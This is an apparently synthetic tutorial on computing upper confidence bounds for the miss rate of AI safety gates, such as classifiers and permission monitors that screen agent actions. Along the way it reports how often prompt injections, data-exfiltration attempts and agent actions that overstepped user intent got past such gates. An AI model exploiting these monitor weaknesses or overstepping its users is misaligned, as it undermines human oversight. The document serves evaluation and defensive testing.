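# Upper confidence bounds on the miss rate of a safety gate, and the rule of three when no misses are observed

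## Safety gates, misses and what a test counts

A safety gate is a check that passes or stops something on its way into or out of an AI system. Some gates check inputs, such as a user's request. Others check the text a model has produced, or an action that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) is about to take, such as running a shell command. The gate can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, a second model acting as judge, or a monitor that follows a conversation as it unfolds. Gates make mistakes, so anyone who buys one wants to know how often harmful cases will get past it. A buyer can estimate this by testing the gate, but chance can noticeably affect the result of a test with a few hundred cases. The standard way to allow for chance is to calculate an upper confidence bound, which is a ceiling on the gate's failure rate with a stated reliability.

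Take a company that runs an AI agent with access to its files and its e-mail. Staff and customers type requests to the agent, and a classifier reads each request first and either lets it through or stops it. A request to summarise a contract is harmless. A request to mail the payroll file to an outside address is harmful. Suppose the company tries the classifier on 1,000 requests, having settled beforehand which ones are harmful, and gets these counts:

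| | Classifier stops it | Classifier lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (300) | 294 correct stops | 6 misses |
| Harmless request (700) | 35 false alarms | 665 correct passes |

A miss is a case that the gate let through but should have stopped. A false alarm is a case that it stopped but should have let through. Some gates have a third verdict, which the tester has to count as either a stop or a pass. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built a gate that can authorise a command to a robot, reject it, or defer and ask a human for more information. They counted a deferral as a stop because the robot does not carry out the task.

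### The miss rate and its denominator

The miss rate, written p, is the probability that the gate lets through a case it should stop:

$$p = P(\text{gate lets the case through} \mid \text{the case is harmful})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", and the condition to its right limits which cases count. Here only harmful requests count, so n is 300. The classifier missed 6 of them, or 2%. Dividing by all 1,000 requests instead gives 0.6%, but that figure also depends on how many harmless requests are in the test. Adding 9,000 more harmless requests would lower it to 0.06% without changing how often the classifier misses harmful ones.

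This slip does the most damage when the gate missed nothing. Zero out of 300 and zero out of 1,000 are both zero, so the wrong denominator leaves no trace in the rate, yet it makes the test look more than three times as long as it was. (A harmful case on which the gate crashed or gave no verdict still belongs in the 300.)

People also confuse the miss rate with a more useful figure, the share of harmful requests among those that got through. In the example, that is 6 of 671, or 0.9%. The company can use it to get some idea of what its agent will face, but unlike the miss rate, it depends on what proportion of all requests are harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful instead of three in ten, the figure for the same classifier would be about 0.002%. The tester chose the three-in-ten mix, so the 0.9% is partly a result of that choice.

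A test's n can exclude much of the material in the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers working with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asked for permission before it ran a command. In each session, the study replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Testers also clicked through ordinary prompts, more than 50 in the longer sessions, but these do not count towards the miss rate, so n is 1,053. Auto mode, an automated gate meant to replace the human approvals, blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and missed 116, or 11%. The testers, who were in effect also a gate, missed 86%.

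The miss rate p has no agreed name in the literature. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call it the "pass guardrail rate" in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety measures). Obi and colleagues call it the acceptance rate for unsafe tasks, and others call it the false-negative rate or the false-accept rate. These rates all have the same denominator, which is the part of the definition to check.

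The definition also doesn't specify which harmful cases to count, and a miss rate means little without that information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the same gate, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) then tested the gate on tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk of an action unclear, and found a miss rate of 81.0%. They attribute the difference to the different workload and do not claim to contradict Anthropic's figure.

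That 81% depends partly on what counts as the gate. Of the 253 state-changing actions that Ji and colleagues recorded, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting its classifier. On the 160 actions that the classifier did examine, the miss rate was 70.3%. The 81% is the miss rate of the whole permission system, which is the figure a buyer concerned about harm needs, and the 70.3% is the miss rate of the classifier alone.

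### Why the false alarm rate belongs beside it

The false alarm rate is the probability that the gate stops a case it should let through. Its denominator includes only harmless cases, so in the example it is 35 of 700, or 5%.

A gate can achieve a miss rate of zero by stopping everything. For this reason, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, a paper on gates that decide whether an agent has really finished its work, insist on reporting both the miss rate and the rate at which the gate wrongly stops things. They add that a gate that passes everything is worse than useless, because it issues approvals.

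One of Obi and colleagues' results is close to the first extreme. Their benchmark has 100 unsafe commands, 83 safe ones and some ambiguous ones. Three systems missed none of the 100 unsafe commands: their own gate, SafeGate, and two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as gates. The three tie on miss rate but differ widely on the 83 safe commands. SafeGate blocked 6, GPT-4o blocked 40, and Gemini blocked 73, or nearly nine in ten, which is too many for a robot to stay in service for long, whatever its miss rate.

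Many gates trade misses against false alarms because they compute a score and compare it with a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor whose score can be another model's estimate of whether the text so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score drops below the threshold. Raising the threshold makes it stop more text, both safe and unsafe, so misses fall and false alarms rise. A vendor can therefore change the miss rate a lot without improving the gate.

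Comparing two gates on their miss rates is therefore fair only if their false alarm rates are about equal. Schirmer and colleagues made such a comparison on mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant a wrong solution. At a false alarm rate of around 30%, monitors that took their score from a model trained to check reasoning steps caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while monitors that used only the solving model's confidence in its words caught about half.

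Using two checks in a row still leaves a tradeoff between misses and false alarms, and how the designer combines them determines which error gets worse. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast first filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage rechecks the flagged ones and may release them. Anthropic reports that the first filter alone would have stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, while the two stages together stopped 0.4%, but misses on the synthetic attacks rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. Bhardwaj and colleagues analyse the reverse arrangement, in which a case gets through only if both gates pass it. Adding the second gate cannot raise the miss rate, because anything that gets past both gates must have got past the first, and it cannot lower the false alarm rate, because anything the first gate blocks stays blocked.

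### The binomial model

The 2% in the example is the observed miss rate, x misses divided by n harmful cases, here 6/300. The true miss rate p is the share of all harmful requests in the population the company has in mind that would get through. The company can't test every such request, so p is unknown and x/n is an estimate of it. Relating x/n to p requires a model of how misses occur in a test. The usual choice is the binomial model, which assumes that the test cases are independent and that the gate misses each with the same probability p.

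The probability comes from the random choice of test cases, even if the classifier always gives the same verdict when it is given the same request. If 2% of the harmful requests in the population would get through, then one drawn at random gets through with probability 2%. Independence means that, for a given miss rate p, the result on one case carries no information about the result on the next, so three hundred rewordings of a single attack would not be independent cases.

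Under these assumptions the probability of exactly x misses in n harmful cases is

$$P(X = x) = \binom{n}{x}\, p^{x}\, (1-p)^{n-x}$$

The factor p^x is the probability that x particular cases all get through, and (1 − p)^(n−x) is the probability that the gate stops all the others. The bracket in front is the number of ways to choose which x of the n cases are the misses. With three cases and one miss, the miss could be the first, second or third, so the bracket equals 3. If p is 0.02, the probability of one miss in three is 3 × 0.02 × 0.98², or about 5.8%.

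Suppose that p is 2% in the company's test. Tests of 300 cases would then average 6 misses, but only about 16% of them would show exactly 6. About 94% would show 2 to 10 misses, an observed rate of 0.7% to 3.3%, even though the gate is the same. Results vary much more in shorter tests. If auto mode's true miss rate on overstepping actions were exactly 17%, most new samples of 52 would contain 4 to 14 misses, or 8% to 27%.

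### What 95% confidence means

The formula gives the likely values of x when p is known, but a buyer knows x and has to infer p. An upper confidence bound, written U, helps with this. It is computed from x and n by a fixed rule, which must put U at or above the true miss rate in at least a stated share of tests. That share is the confidence level, written 1 − α, where α is the largest share of tests in which U may be too low. The usual confidence level is 95%, which makes α 0.05.

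If 1,000 companies test the same classifier, whose true miss rate is 2%, and each draws its own sample of 300 harmful requests, their counts of misses will vary with the sample, and so will their values of U. On average, at least 950 of the companies will get a bound of 2% or more. The rest, up to 50 on average, will get a bound below the true rate, and they can't tell this from their own results.

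The 95% in a 95% upper bound describes how often, across many tests, the method gives a bound that is at least as high as the true miss rate. It is not the probability that a particular gate with a bound of, say, 4% has a miss rate below 4%. Suppose 1,000 vendors sell 1,000 different gates, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and each vendor runs a test and computes a 95% bound. Up to about 50 of the bounds will fall below 5% by chance, and every one of those gates will have a miss rate above its bound. The 95% therefore doesn't apply to a gate that someone picks because its bound is low.

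*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this misreading the "fundamental confidence fallacy" and traces it to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. Before the test, the rule has at least a 95% chance of producing a bound that holds, but once the test is over, the particular bound it produced either holds or does not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of studies on how people read such results, found the mistake in every population investigated, including people with long experience and a substantial education. Assigning a probability to the bound for one particular gate requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which miss rates were plausible before the test.

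*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, points out that the 95% describes how often such intervals are right only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. For a safety gate, the assumptions are that the binomial model holds and that the test cases represent the population of harmful cases. If the company drew its 300 requests from last year's attacks and this year's attacks are different, the bound applies only to last year's miss rate.

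## Why a buyer should ask for an upper bound and not only the observed rate

An observed miss rate of 0% sounds like a good result, but a poor gate will often achieve it if the test is short. Under the binomial model, the probability that the gate stops all n harmful cases, which makes the test a clean one, is

$$P(X = 0) = (1-p)^n$$

A gate that misses 5% of harmful cases therefore has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of getting through 20 such cases without a miss. The table gives this chance for other miss rates and test lengths.

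| True miss rate | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

A buyer who hears only "0% missed" doesn't know how many harmful cases the gate was tested on. Zero misses in 100 cases is strong evidence against a miss rate of 5%, but zero misses in 20 is weak evidence. Even a gate that misses one harmful case in ten will catch all 20 about one time in eight.

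### Two gates compared

Suppose gate A missed 0 of 30 harmful cases and gate B missed 2 of 2,000. A buyer who compares only the observed miss rates, 0% for A and 0.1% for B, would pick A. The same buyer would pick B after comparing the 95% upper bounds, which are about 9.5% for A and 0.31% for B. The next section shows how to compute these bounds.

The bound for A is so high because a gate that misses 9.5% of harmful cases still has a 5% chance of missing none in a test of 30. Such a gate would have missed about 190 of B's 2,000 cases. A isn't necessarily the worse gate, since it might miss only one case in a million, but a test of 30 cases is too small to show that.

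An upper bound is enough because the buyer is hurt only if the true miss rate is higher than claimed. If the seller claims 1% and the true rate is 4%, more harm gets through than the buyer planned for, whereas a true rate of 0.2% means the gate is better than expected. A lower bound would help someone who has to prove that a gate is bad, such as a customer who wants a refund.

A one-sided 95% upper bound is also lower than the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval from the same data. The two-sided interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end is a 97.5% bound. For gate A, the one-sided bound is 9.5% and the upper end of the two-sided interval is 11.6%. A buyer comparing two sellers should check that both used the same convention.

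### What the seller gains by testing more

A short test can make a poor gate look good if buyers compare observed rates, but it gives a high upper bound even when it finds no misses. With no misses, the bound is 14% after 20 cases, 3% after 100, and 0.3% after 1,000, so the seller of a good gate can get a lower bound by running more cases. More testing helps the seller of a poor gate much less. A gate that misses 5% would miss about 100 cases in 2,000, for a bound of about 5.9%, and further testing would only bring the bound closer to 5%.

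Sellers can fairly object that an upper bound penalizes a good gate that has been tested on few cases. Suppose a small company's gate misses only 0.1% of harmful cases, but the company has tested it on just 30. The test will almost certainly show no misses, which gives an upper bound of 9.5%. A larger rival's gate misses 2% of harmful cases, and a test on 2,000 cases finds 40 misses, which gives an upper bound of about 2.6%. A buyer who ranks the two gates by their bounds will choose the rival's, even though its true miss rate is 20 times as high.

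The objection is correct about the quality of the two gates, but the buyer can't see quality directly. The bound depends on the amount of evidence as well as on the gate, and 30 cases without a miss are weak evidence, since a gate that misses 5% would produce them 21% of the time. The small company can fix this by testing more harmful cases, though that may be expensive if they are scarce (Anthropic's set of real overstepping actions, for example, had only 52). A buyer who suspects that the gate is good might then offer to share the cost. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much damage a miss would do, which a later section covers. The buyer should ask for x and n along with the bound, because a high bound can come from 40 misses or from a short test with none, and the buyer should respond differently to each.

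### Choosing among many sellers

Short tests mislead buyers even more when there are several sellers. Suppose ten sellers each test a gate on 20 cases, and all ten gates miss 5%. The probability that at least one of them has a clean test is

$$1 - (1 - 0.95^{20})^{10} \approx 98.8\%$$

On average, three or four of the ten gates will have a clean test, meaning no observed misses. A buyer who picks one of these still gets a 5% miss rate, the same as by choosing at random from all ten. Even if one of the ten is much better, picking a gate with a clean test helps only a little. If the better gate has a 1% miss rate and the buyer chooses at random among the gates with clean tests, the buyer has about a 23% chance of getting it, compared with 10% when choosing from all ten.

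The bound protects the buyer in this example, because every gate with a clean test has a bound of 14%, well above the true miss rate of 5%. But choosing the lowest of many bounds weakens the protection, as with the 1,000 vendors earlier. If all ten gates had a true miss rate of 15%, there would be a 33% chance that at least one had a clean test, and its seller would show a bound of 14%, which is too low.

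One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of sellers. With ten sellers and an α of 5%, each bound needs 99.5% confidence, so that the chance that any of the ten is too low is at most 5%. A test of 20 cases with no misses then gives an upper bound of 23%. The correction only works if the buyer knows how many tests there were, and sellers with bad results may not report them. A simpler remedy is to choose a gate, test it again on new cases, and calculate the bound from the new results alone.

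### Using the observed rate as if it were a bound

A single company can make the same mistake by trying many thresholds on the same test cases and keeping one that looks acceptable. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often this fails. They studied detectors that identify machine faults from sound or flag AI-generated images. The detector gives each input a risk score, and the system accepts the input if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise the system abstains, for example by passing the input to a person.

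The user sets a budget, the highest acceptable share of errors among the accepted inputs. The denominator is everything the system accepts, so this share is not a miss rate, but the statistical problem is the same. The rule that Zhou and Wang call naive picks the loosest threshold at which the observed error rate on a set of labelled cases is within the budget. They compared it with three rules that require an upper confidence bound on the error rate to be within the budget. One uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, one uses the simpler and looser Hoeffding bound, and one uses a newer bound derived from betting strategies. All three are set for 90% confidence and apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of thresholds tried.

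Zhou and Wang ran 100 simulated trials in each setting. In each trial, every rule chose a threshold using 200 cases, and they then checked its error rate on 5,000 new ones. The naive rule exceeded a 5% budget in 49% of trials when a tenth of inputs were errors, 73% when three tenths were, and 70% when half were. They also split real detector scores randomly in half 50 times. The naive rule exceeded its budget in 20% to 68% of splits for machine sounds and 34% to 52% for images, depending on the budget and the scoring method. The three rules with valid bounds never exceeded the budget in 2,700 simulated runs and exceeded it twice in 3,000 runs on real scores.

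A valid rule that finds no acceptable threshold accepts nothing and so can't go over its budget, which makes the valid rules' record less impressive than it sounds. In 15 of the 27 simulated combinations of rule, budget and share of errors, the average share of inputs accepted was zero to three decimal places. With a 5% budget and errors in a tenth of inputs, the naive rule accepted 85% of inputs and the Clopper-Pearson rule less than 1%. As in the small seller's complaint, 200 cases were too few to support the claim. With a 10% budget, the Clopper-Pearson rule accepted 55% of inputs and still never went over.

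The upper bound also depends on the method used to compute it. In a separate check with a true rate of 10% and 200 cases, 95% upper bounds averaged 14.3% with the Clopper-Pearson method and 18.7% with Hoeffding's. Both methods are valid, so a buyer who compares one seller's Clopper-Pearson bound with another's Hoeffding bound is partly comparing the methods.

Zhou and Wang also found that valid bounds can fail when the new cases come from different groups than the old ones. In a simulation with six groups and a 10% budget, the Clopper-Pearson rule never exceeded the budget when all six groups appeared in both the old and new cases. When the rule set its threshold using three groups and was tested on the other three, it exceeded the budget in 27% of trials. With the image detector and a 20% budget, the rule exceeded the budget in every run where the new images included output from all three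 of the hardest image generators, and in no run where they included output from at most one of them.

### Zeros in developers' reports

Developers do publish observed zeros without a bound. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. One test used 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any environment. In this setting, auto mode combines a classifier that checks the agent's actions with probes that look for injected instructions in what it reads.

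The card gives these counts but no confidence bound, and a note under the table says that the best scores are marked without accounting for the margin of error. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was less careful, reporting the zero and the number of scenarios in its opening paragraph without mentioning uncertainty.

A buyer can work out the bound from the counts. Ten attempts at the same scenario are hardly independent, so it is safer to count each scenario as one case. On that basis, 0 of 129 gives a 95% bound of 2.3%, whereas counting all 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%. The older Claude Opus 4.8, also with auto mode on, had a single successful attack, so one of its scenarios counts as a miss and its bound is 3.6%.

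These results also measure the model and the gate together. With the safeguards off and the model using extended thinking, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only 11 of the 129 scenarios, so in most of them the gate may have had nothing to stop. Claude Mythos 5 also had 0 successful attacks in 129 scenarios with auto mode on, but 71 without it, so its result is much better evidence about the gate. If we count only the scenarios where attacks succeeded without the gate, the upper bound on the gate's miss rate is about 4% for Mythos 5 and 24% for Opus 5. Both figures are rough because the runs with and without auto mode were separate.

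The problem is worse for a second zero, from Anthropic's announcement about Claude Code. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without the safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, which is an expected total of less than one success in 720 attempts. So the zero is good news about the models but almost no evidence about the gate. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a more demanding test, using synthetic attacks built to find the classifier's weaknesses. Auto mode missed 12% of those at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

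### What to write into an acceptance test

Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, proposes terms on which a buyer might accept a gate. ZeroGate checks, just before an AI agent acts, that the action exactly matches the one an approval service signed off earlier. The proposed pilot starts with a list of the actions it covers, correct decisions settled by someone independent, agreed limits on failure, and a named person responsible for undoing the deployment. The tester then tries to bypass the gate, alter an approved action, reuse an old approval and exploit out-of-date information. The pilot's report gives the number of false allows (called misses here) over the number of attempts the gate should have stopped, and shows errors and uncertainty.

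Wang has not tried these terms with a buyer, and the terms do not include a confidence level or a numerical limit. The buyer has to set both, for example by requiring that the 95% upper bound on the miss rate be at most 1%.

An upper bound should come with a description of the test, as Wang's result shows. The core of ZeroGate allowed none of the 1,360 actions it should have stopped, and Wang gives a two-sided 95% interval from 0 to 0.282%. But the 1,360 actions come from 68 scenario templates, each adapted to four domains and repeated five times, and Wang warns that the interval doesn't establish an error rate in real use. If only the 68 templates count as separate cases, the one-sided 95% bound is 4.3%.

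Wang also treats any unexplained false allow as a reason to halt until someone has investigated. That is sensible for safety, but using it as the pass mark would favor small tests, as observed rates do. A gate that misses one harmful case in 1,000 has a 97% chance of showing no misses in a test of 30 cases, but only a 14% chance in a test of 2,000. If a single miss meant rejection, the seller would have a reason to stop at 30. The buyer can avoid this by investigating every miss but basing the pass mark on the upper bound. Gate B could then pass with its 2 misses in 2,000, provided that both misses still count after someone has explained them.

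## How the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is computed

The 95% upper bounds for gates A and B use a method from Clopper and Pearson's *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934). The paper opens with the remark that a single estimate is of little use without a measure of its reliability, and the buyer has the same complaint about an observed rate of 0%. The method needs only the number of misses x, the number of harmful cases n and the confidence level.

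### Raising the miss rate until the result becomes unlikely

Suppose a gate missed 2 of 300 harmful cases, an observed miss rate of 0.67%. To find the upper bound, we calculate, for each candidate miss rate, the probability that a gate with that rate would miss 2 or fewer of 300 cases.

| Candidate miss rate | Chance of 2 or fewer misses in 300 |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 42% |
| 1.5% | 17% |
| 2.0% | 6.0% |
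| 2.08% | 5.0% |
| 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 3.0% | 0.6% |

A gate with a miss rate of 1% would often have 2 misses or fewer, so the result doesn't rule out 1%. At a miss rate of 3%, the gate would miss 9 on average and would almost never miss 2 or fewer. The chance of 2 or fewer misses falls to 5% at a miss rate of 2.08%, which is the 95% upper bound.

Statisticians call this procedure test inversion, because each row of the table is a hypothesis test. The test rejects a candidate rate if so few misses would have a probability of α or less, and U is the point at which rejection begins. In symbols, U is the solution of

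$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i}\, U^{i}\,(1-U)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

The sum includes every count from 0 to x because fewer misses would be even stronger evidence against a high rate. Using only the probability of exactly x misses wouldn't work, since in a long test any single count is fairly unlikely even at the true rate. In the example, at a miss rate of 2.08%, the chances of zero, one, and two misses are 0.18%, 1.15%, and 3.67%, which add up to 5%.

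The equation has exactly one solution when x is less than n, because the sum falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the miss rate p goes from 0 to 1. The reason it falls can be seen by modeling each test case as a random number between 0 and 1, which the gate misses if the number is below p. Raising p can turn stops into misses but never the reverse, so a low count becomes less likely. If the gate missed all n cases, the sum is 1 at every rate, so no candidate rate is rejected, and U is 1 by convention.

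### The beta formula

Nobody has to search for U by hand. In the picture with random numbers, the gate has x misses or fewer exactly when the (x+1)th smallest of the n numbers is at least p. That number follows a known distribution, the beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. The bound is therefore the value that this distribution stays below with probability 1 − α:

$$U = \text{Beta}(1-\alpha;\; x+1,\; n-x)$$

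Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives the same formula with calculus and gives the software commands. For 2 misses in 300, a buyer can type BETAINV(0.95, 3, 298) into Excel or qbeta(0.95, 3, 298) into the statistics program R, and both return 0.0208. Scholz also gives a test case for checking code, in which 12 events in 1,600 trials have a 95% upper bound of 0.01212334.

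An easy mistake is to enter x and n − x + 1 as the parameters, which belong to the formula for a lower bound. If the quantile level is still 0.95, the software returns the upper bound for x − 1 misses instead of x. For 2 misses in 300, the result is 1.57%, which is plausible enough that the error is easy to overlook.

When n is large and misses are few, U is approximately a constant divided by n. The constant is half the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with 2(x + 1) degrees of freedom, so it depends only on the number of misses, x. Liu and Kott list this formula, which comes from approximating the binomial distribution with the simpler Poisson distribution, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*.

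| Misses | 95% upper bound, large n |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n |
| 1 | 4.74/n |
| 2 | 6.30/n |
| 3 | 7.75/n |

For 2 misses in 300, this gives 2.10%, compared with the exact bound of 2.08%. The first miss raises the bound by about 1.75/n and the next two by about 1.5/n each, although every miss adds only 1/n to the observed rate. For the classifier in the first section, which missed 6 of 300, the exact bound is 3.9%, about twice the observed 2%.

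### Why the bound holds in at least 95% of tests

Coverage is the share of tests in which the bound is at or above the true miss rate. The Clopper-Pearson bound has coverage of at least 1 − α whatever the true miss rate is.

More misses always give a higher bound. When the miss rate equals the bound for x misses, the chance of x or fewer misses is exactly α. The chance of x + 1 or fewer is then more than α, so the rate has to be higher to bring that chance down to α. A test of n cases therefore has n + 1 possible bounds, written in ascending order as U(0), U(1) and so on up to U(n) = 1.

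Now take any true miss rate p. If p is no higher than U(0), every possible bound is high enough and the method can't fail. Otherwise, let k be the largest number of misses whose bound is below p. The bound is too low exactly when the test shows k misses or fewer. If the true rate were U(k), that would happen with probability α, by the definition of U(k). The true rate is higher than U(k), so it happens less often:

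$$P_p\big(U(X) < p\big) = P_p(X \le k) < P_{U(k)}(X \le k) = \alpha$$

The subscript shows which miss rate the probability assumes. Statisticians call the method exact because it does not rely on a large n or a normal approximation.

In the earlier example, 1,000 companies each tested the same classifier, with a true miss rate of 2%, on 300 cases. The upper bound is 0.99% for a company that sees no misses, 1.57% for one miss and 2.08% for two. The bound is therefore below the true 2% only when a company sees no misses or one, which has a probability of 1.7%. About 17 of the 1,000 companies would get a bound that is too low, well under the 50 permitted at 95% confidence.

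The gap between 17 and 50 exists because misses come in whole numbers. If the true rate were 2.08%, just below U(2), the coverage would be 98.7%. At 2.09%, just above U(2), a test with two misses also gives a bound below the true rate, and coverage drops to 95.1%. As p increases further, coverage rises again until p passes U(3). MIT's *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015), a course handout, uses these jumps to explain why no interval for a binomial rate can have exactly 95% coverage at every p. There are only n + 1 possible results, each with its own interval, and coverage jumps whenever p crosses the end of one of them.

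Coverage is highest for gates with very low miss rates. With 300 test cases, the upper bound is at least 0.99% even when no misses are observed, so it can never fall below the true miss rate of a gate that misses less than 0.99% of cases.

The proof applies to one bound, computed once, for a gate fixed beforehand. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore applies a Bonferroni correction when combining many Clopper-Pearson limits into a reliability certificate for chains of AI agents.

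Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, make no such correction. Their gate decides whether a simple model may replace an expensive one on a given input. The procedure tries thresholds from the loosest upwards and keeps the first whose Clopper-Pearson bound is within the budget. They argue that testing in a fixed order makes a correction unnecessary, but the principle they cite requires the search to stop at the first threshold that fails, and their search continues past failures. Each new threshold is another chance for a bound to be too low by luck, so the stated confidence level isn't guaranteed.

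### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is a 97.5% bound, and it solves the same equation with α/2 in place of α. With no misses in n trials, it is about 3.69/n, compared with 3.00/n for the one-sided 95% bound. With 2 misses in 300, it is 2.39%, compared with 2.08%. If software offers only two-sided intervals, the upper end of a 90% interval can be used as the one-sided 95% bound, because the two are equal.

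Reports often don't say whether their bound is one-sided or two-sided. If a test of a hundred or more cases had no misses, a buyer can usually find out by multiplying the reported bound by the number of cases, n.

| Bound × n after a clean test | Likely method |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | one-sided Clopper-Pearson at 90% |
| 2.7 | one-sided Wilson at 95% |
| 3.0 | one-sided Clopper-Pearson at 95% |
| 3.7 | two-sided Clopper-Pearson at 95% |
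| 3.8 | two-sided Wilson at 95% |

Wang's ZeroGate interval ended at 0.282% after 1,360 attempts. The product of these two numbers is 3.84, which fits a two-sided Wilson interval, an approximation described below. The exact two-sided interval would end at 0.271%, and the exact one-sided bound would be 0.220%.

The products are a little lower in short tests. Gate A's 9.5% times 30 is 2.85, which looks more like a Wilson bound than a Clopper-Pearson one. Computing (1 − U)^n is a safer check, because it gives the α used for any Clopper-Pearson bound from a test with no misses. For gate A, it is 0.905 to the power of 30, or 0.05. If there were misses, the buyer can put the reported U into the binomial sum and check whether the result is closer to 0.05 or 0.025.

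The tester should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before seeing the result. If the tester plans a two-sided interval but assigns all of α to the upper end when no misses appear, because the lower end is already zero, coverage can fall below the stated confidence level. In the MIT handout's example, with 20 trials and a confidence level of 99%, this switch lowers the upper end from 23.3% to 20.6%, and coverage falls to 98.7% at some true rates. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, introduced a rule of this kind in 2004 and withdrew it in 2007 because it did not guarantee the stated coverage.

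After the switch, a buyer who uses only the upper end still has a valid one-sided bound at the original α, but the seller can't call the pair of numbers a 95% interval.

### Other formulas, compared on a clean test

Several other formulas for a nominal 95% upper bound give clearly different results when a test has no misses. The table shows their one-sided bounds after 0 misses in 300 cases. The last column gives the chance that a gate whose true miss rate equals the bound would miss none of the 300 cases.

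| Method | Upper bound | Chance of a clean test at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 100% |
| Cai | 0.68% | 13% |
| Mid-P | 0.76% | 10% |
| Wilson | 0.89% | 6.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.99% | 5% |
| Hoeffding | 7.1% | under one in a billion |

If the last column is above 5%, the 95% claim is false for some gates. For example, a gate with a miss rate just above Cai's 0.68% bound shows no misses in about 13% of tests, and each of those tests gives a bound below the true miss rate.

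The Wald bound is the one in most introductory textbooks. It treats the observed rate as if it followed a bell curve, and adds a margin to it:

$$U = \hat{p} + z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$$

Here p̂ is the observed rate x/n, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. After a clean test, p̂ and the margin are both zero, so the upper bound is zero too. This happens more often with better gates. A gate with a miss rate of 0.1% has a clean test of 300 cases 74% of the time, so its Wald bound is wrong at least that often. The Wald bound does better when some misses are observed, but it is still unreliable. For the classifier with a true miss rate of 2%, it is too low in about 15% of tests of 300 cases, whereas a 95% bound should be too low in at most 5%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the coverage of the two-sided version chaotic and warn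 that the usual textbook advice on when it is safe can't be trusted.

Wilson's formula also relies on a bell curve, but it works out the margin at the candidate miss rate and not at the observed one:

$$U = \frac{x + z^2/2 + z\sqrt{x(n-x)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

With no misses, the Wilson bound reduces to z²/(n + z²), or 2.71/302.71, which is 0.89%. This is positive but slightly too low. A gate with a true miss rate of 0.93% has a 0.9907³⁰⁰, or 6.1%, chance of producing no misses in 300 cases, and the bound is then below the true rate. With one or more misses, the bound is above the true rate, so coverage at this rate is 93.9%, below the intended 95%.

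Hoeffding's bound errs in the other direction. It adds a fixed margin to the observed rate:

$$U = \hat{p} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$$

Hoeffding's margin has to be large enough for any miss rate, including 50%, where results vary most. Results for a good gate vary far less, but the formula doesn't use this. The margin also shrinks only as 1/√n. If no misses are observed, it takes about 15,000 cases to bring Hoeffding's bound down to 1%, compared with about 300 for Clopper-Pearson.

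*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) leaves the one-sided Wald and Wilson bounds out of its comparison, citing a 2005 paper by T. Tony Cai that found they perform very poorly. Brown and colleagues, including Cai, recommend Wilson's method for small samples, but their advice concerns two-sided intervals. Liu and Kott point out that a two-sided interval can be wrong too often at one end and too rarely at the other, and the errors cancel in the total. A buyer who uses only the upper end doesn't benefit from this cancellation.

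The criticism of the Wilson bound is based on miss rates of every size, and it is too harsh for the low miss rates of a good safety gate. Liu and Kott computed the coverage of ten one-sided methods for samples of 30. Their plots show lower bounds for high rates, which mirror upper bounds for low rates. At low rates, Wilson's coverage tends to be above 95%, with some dips below it, such as the 93.9% above. A seller who reports a Wilson bound for a good gate is therefore not misleading buyers by much.

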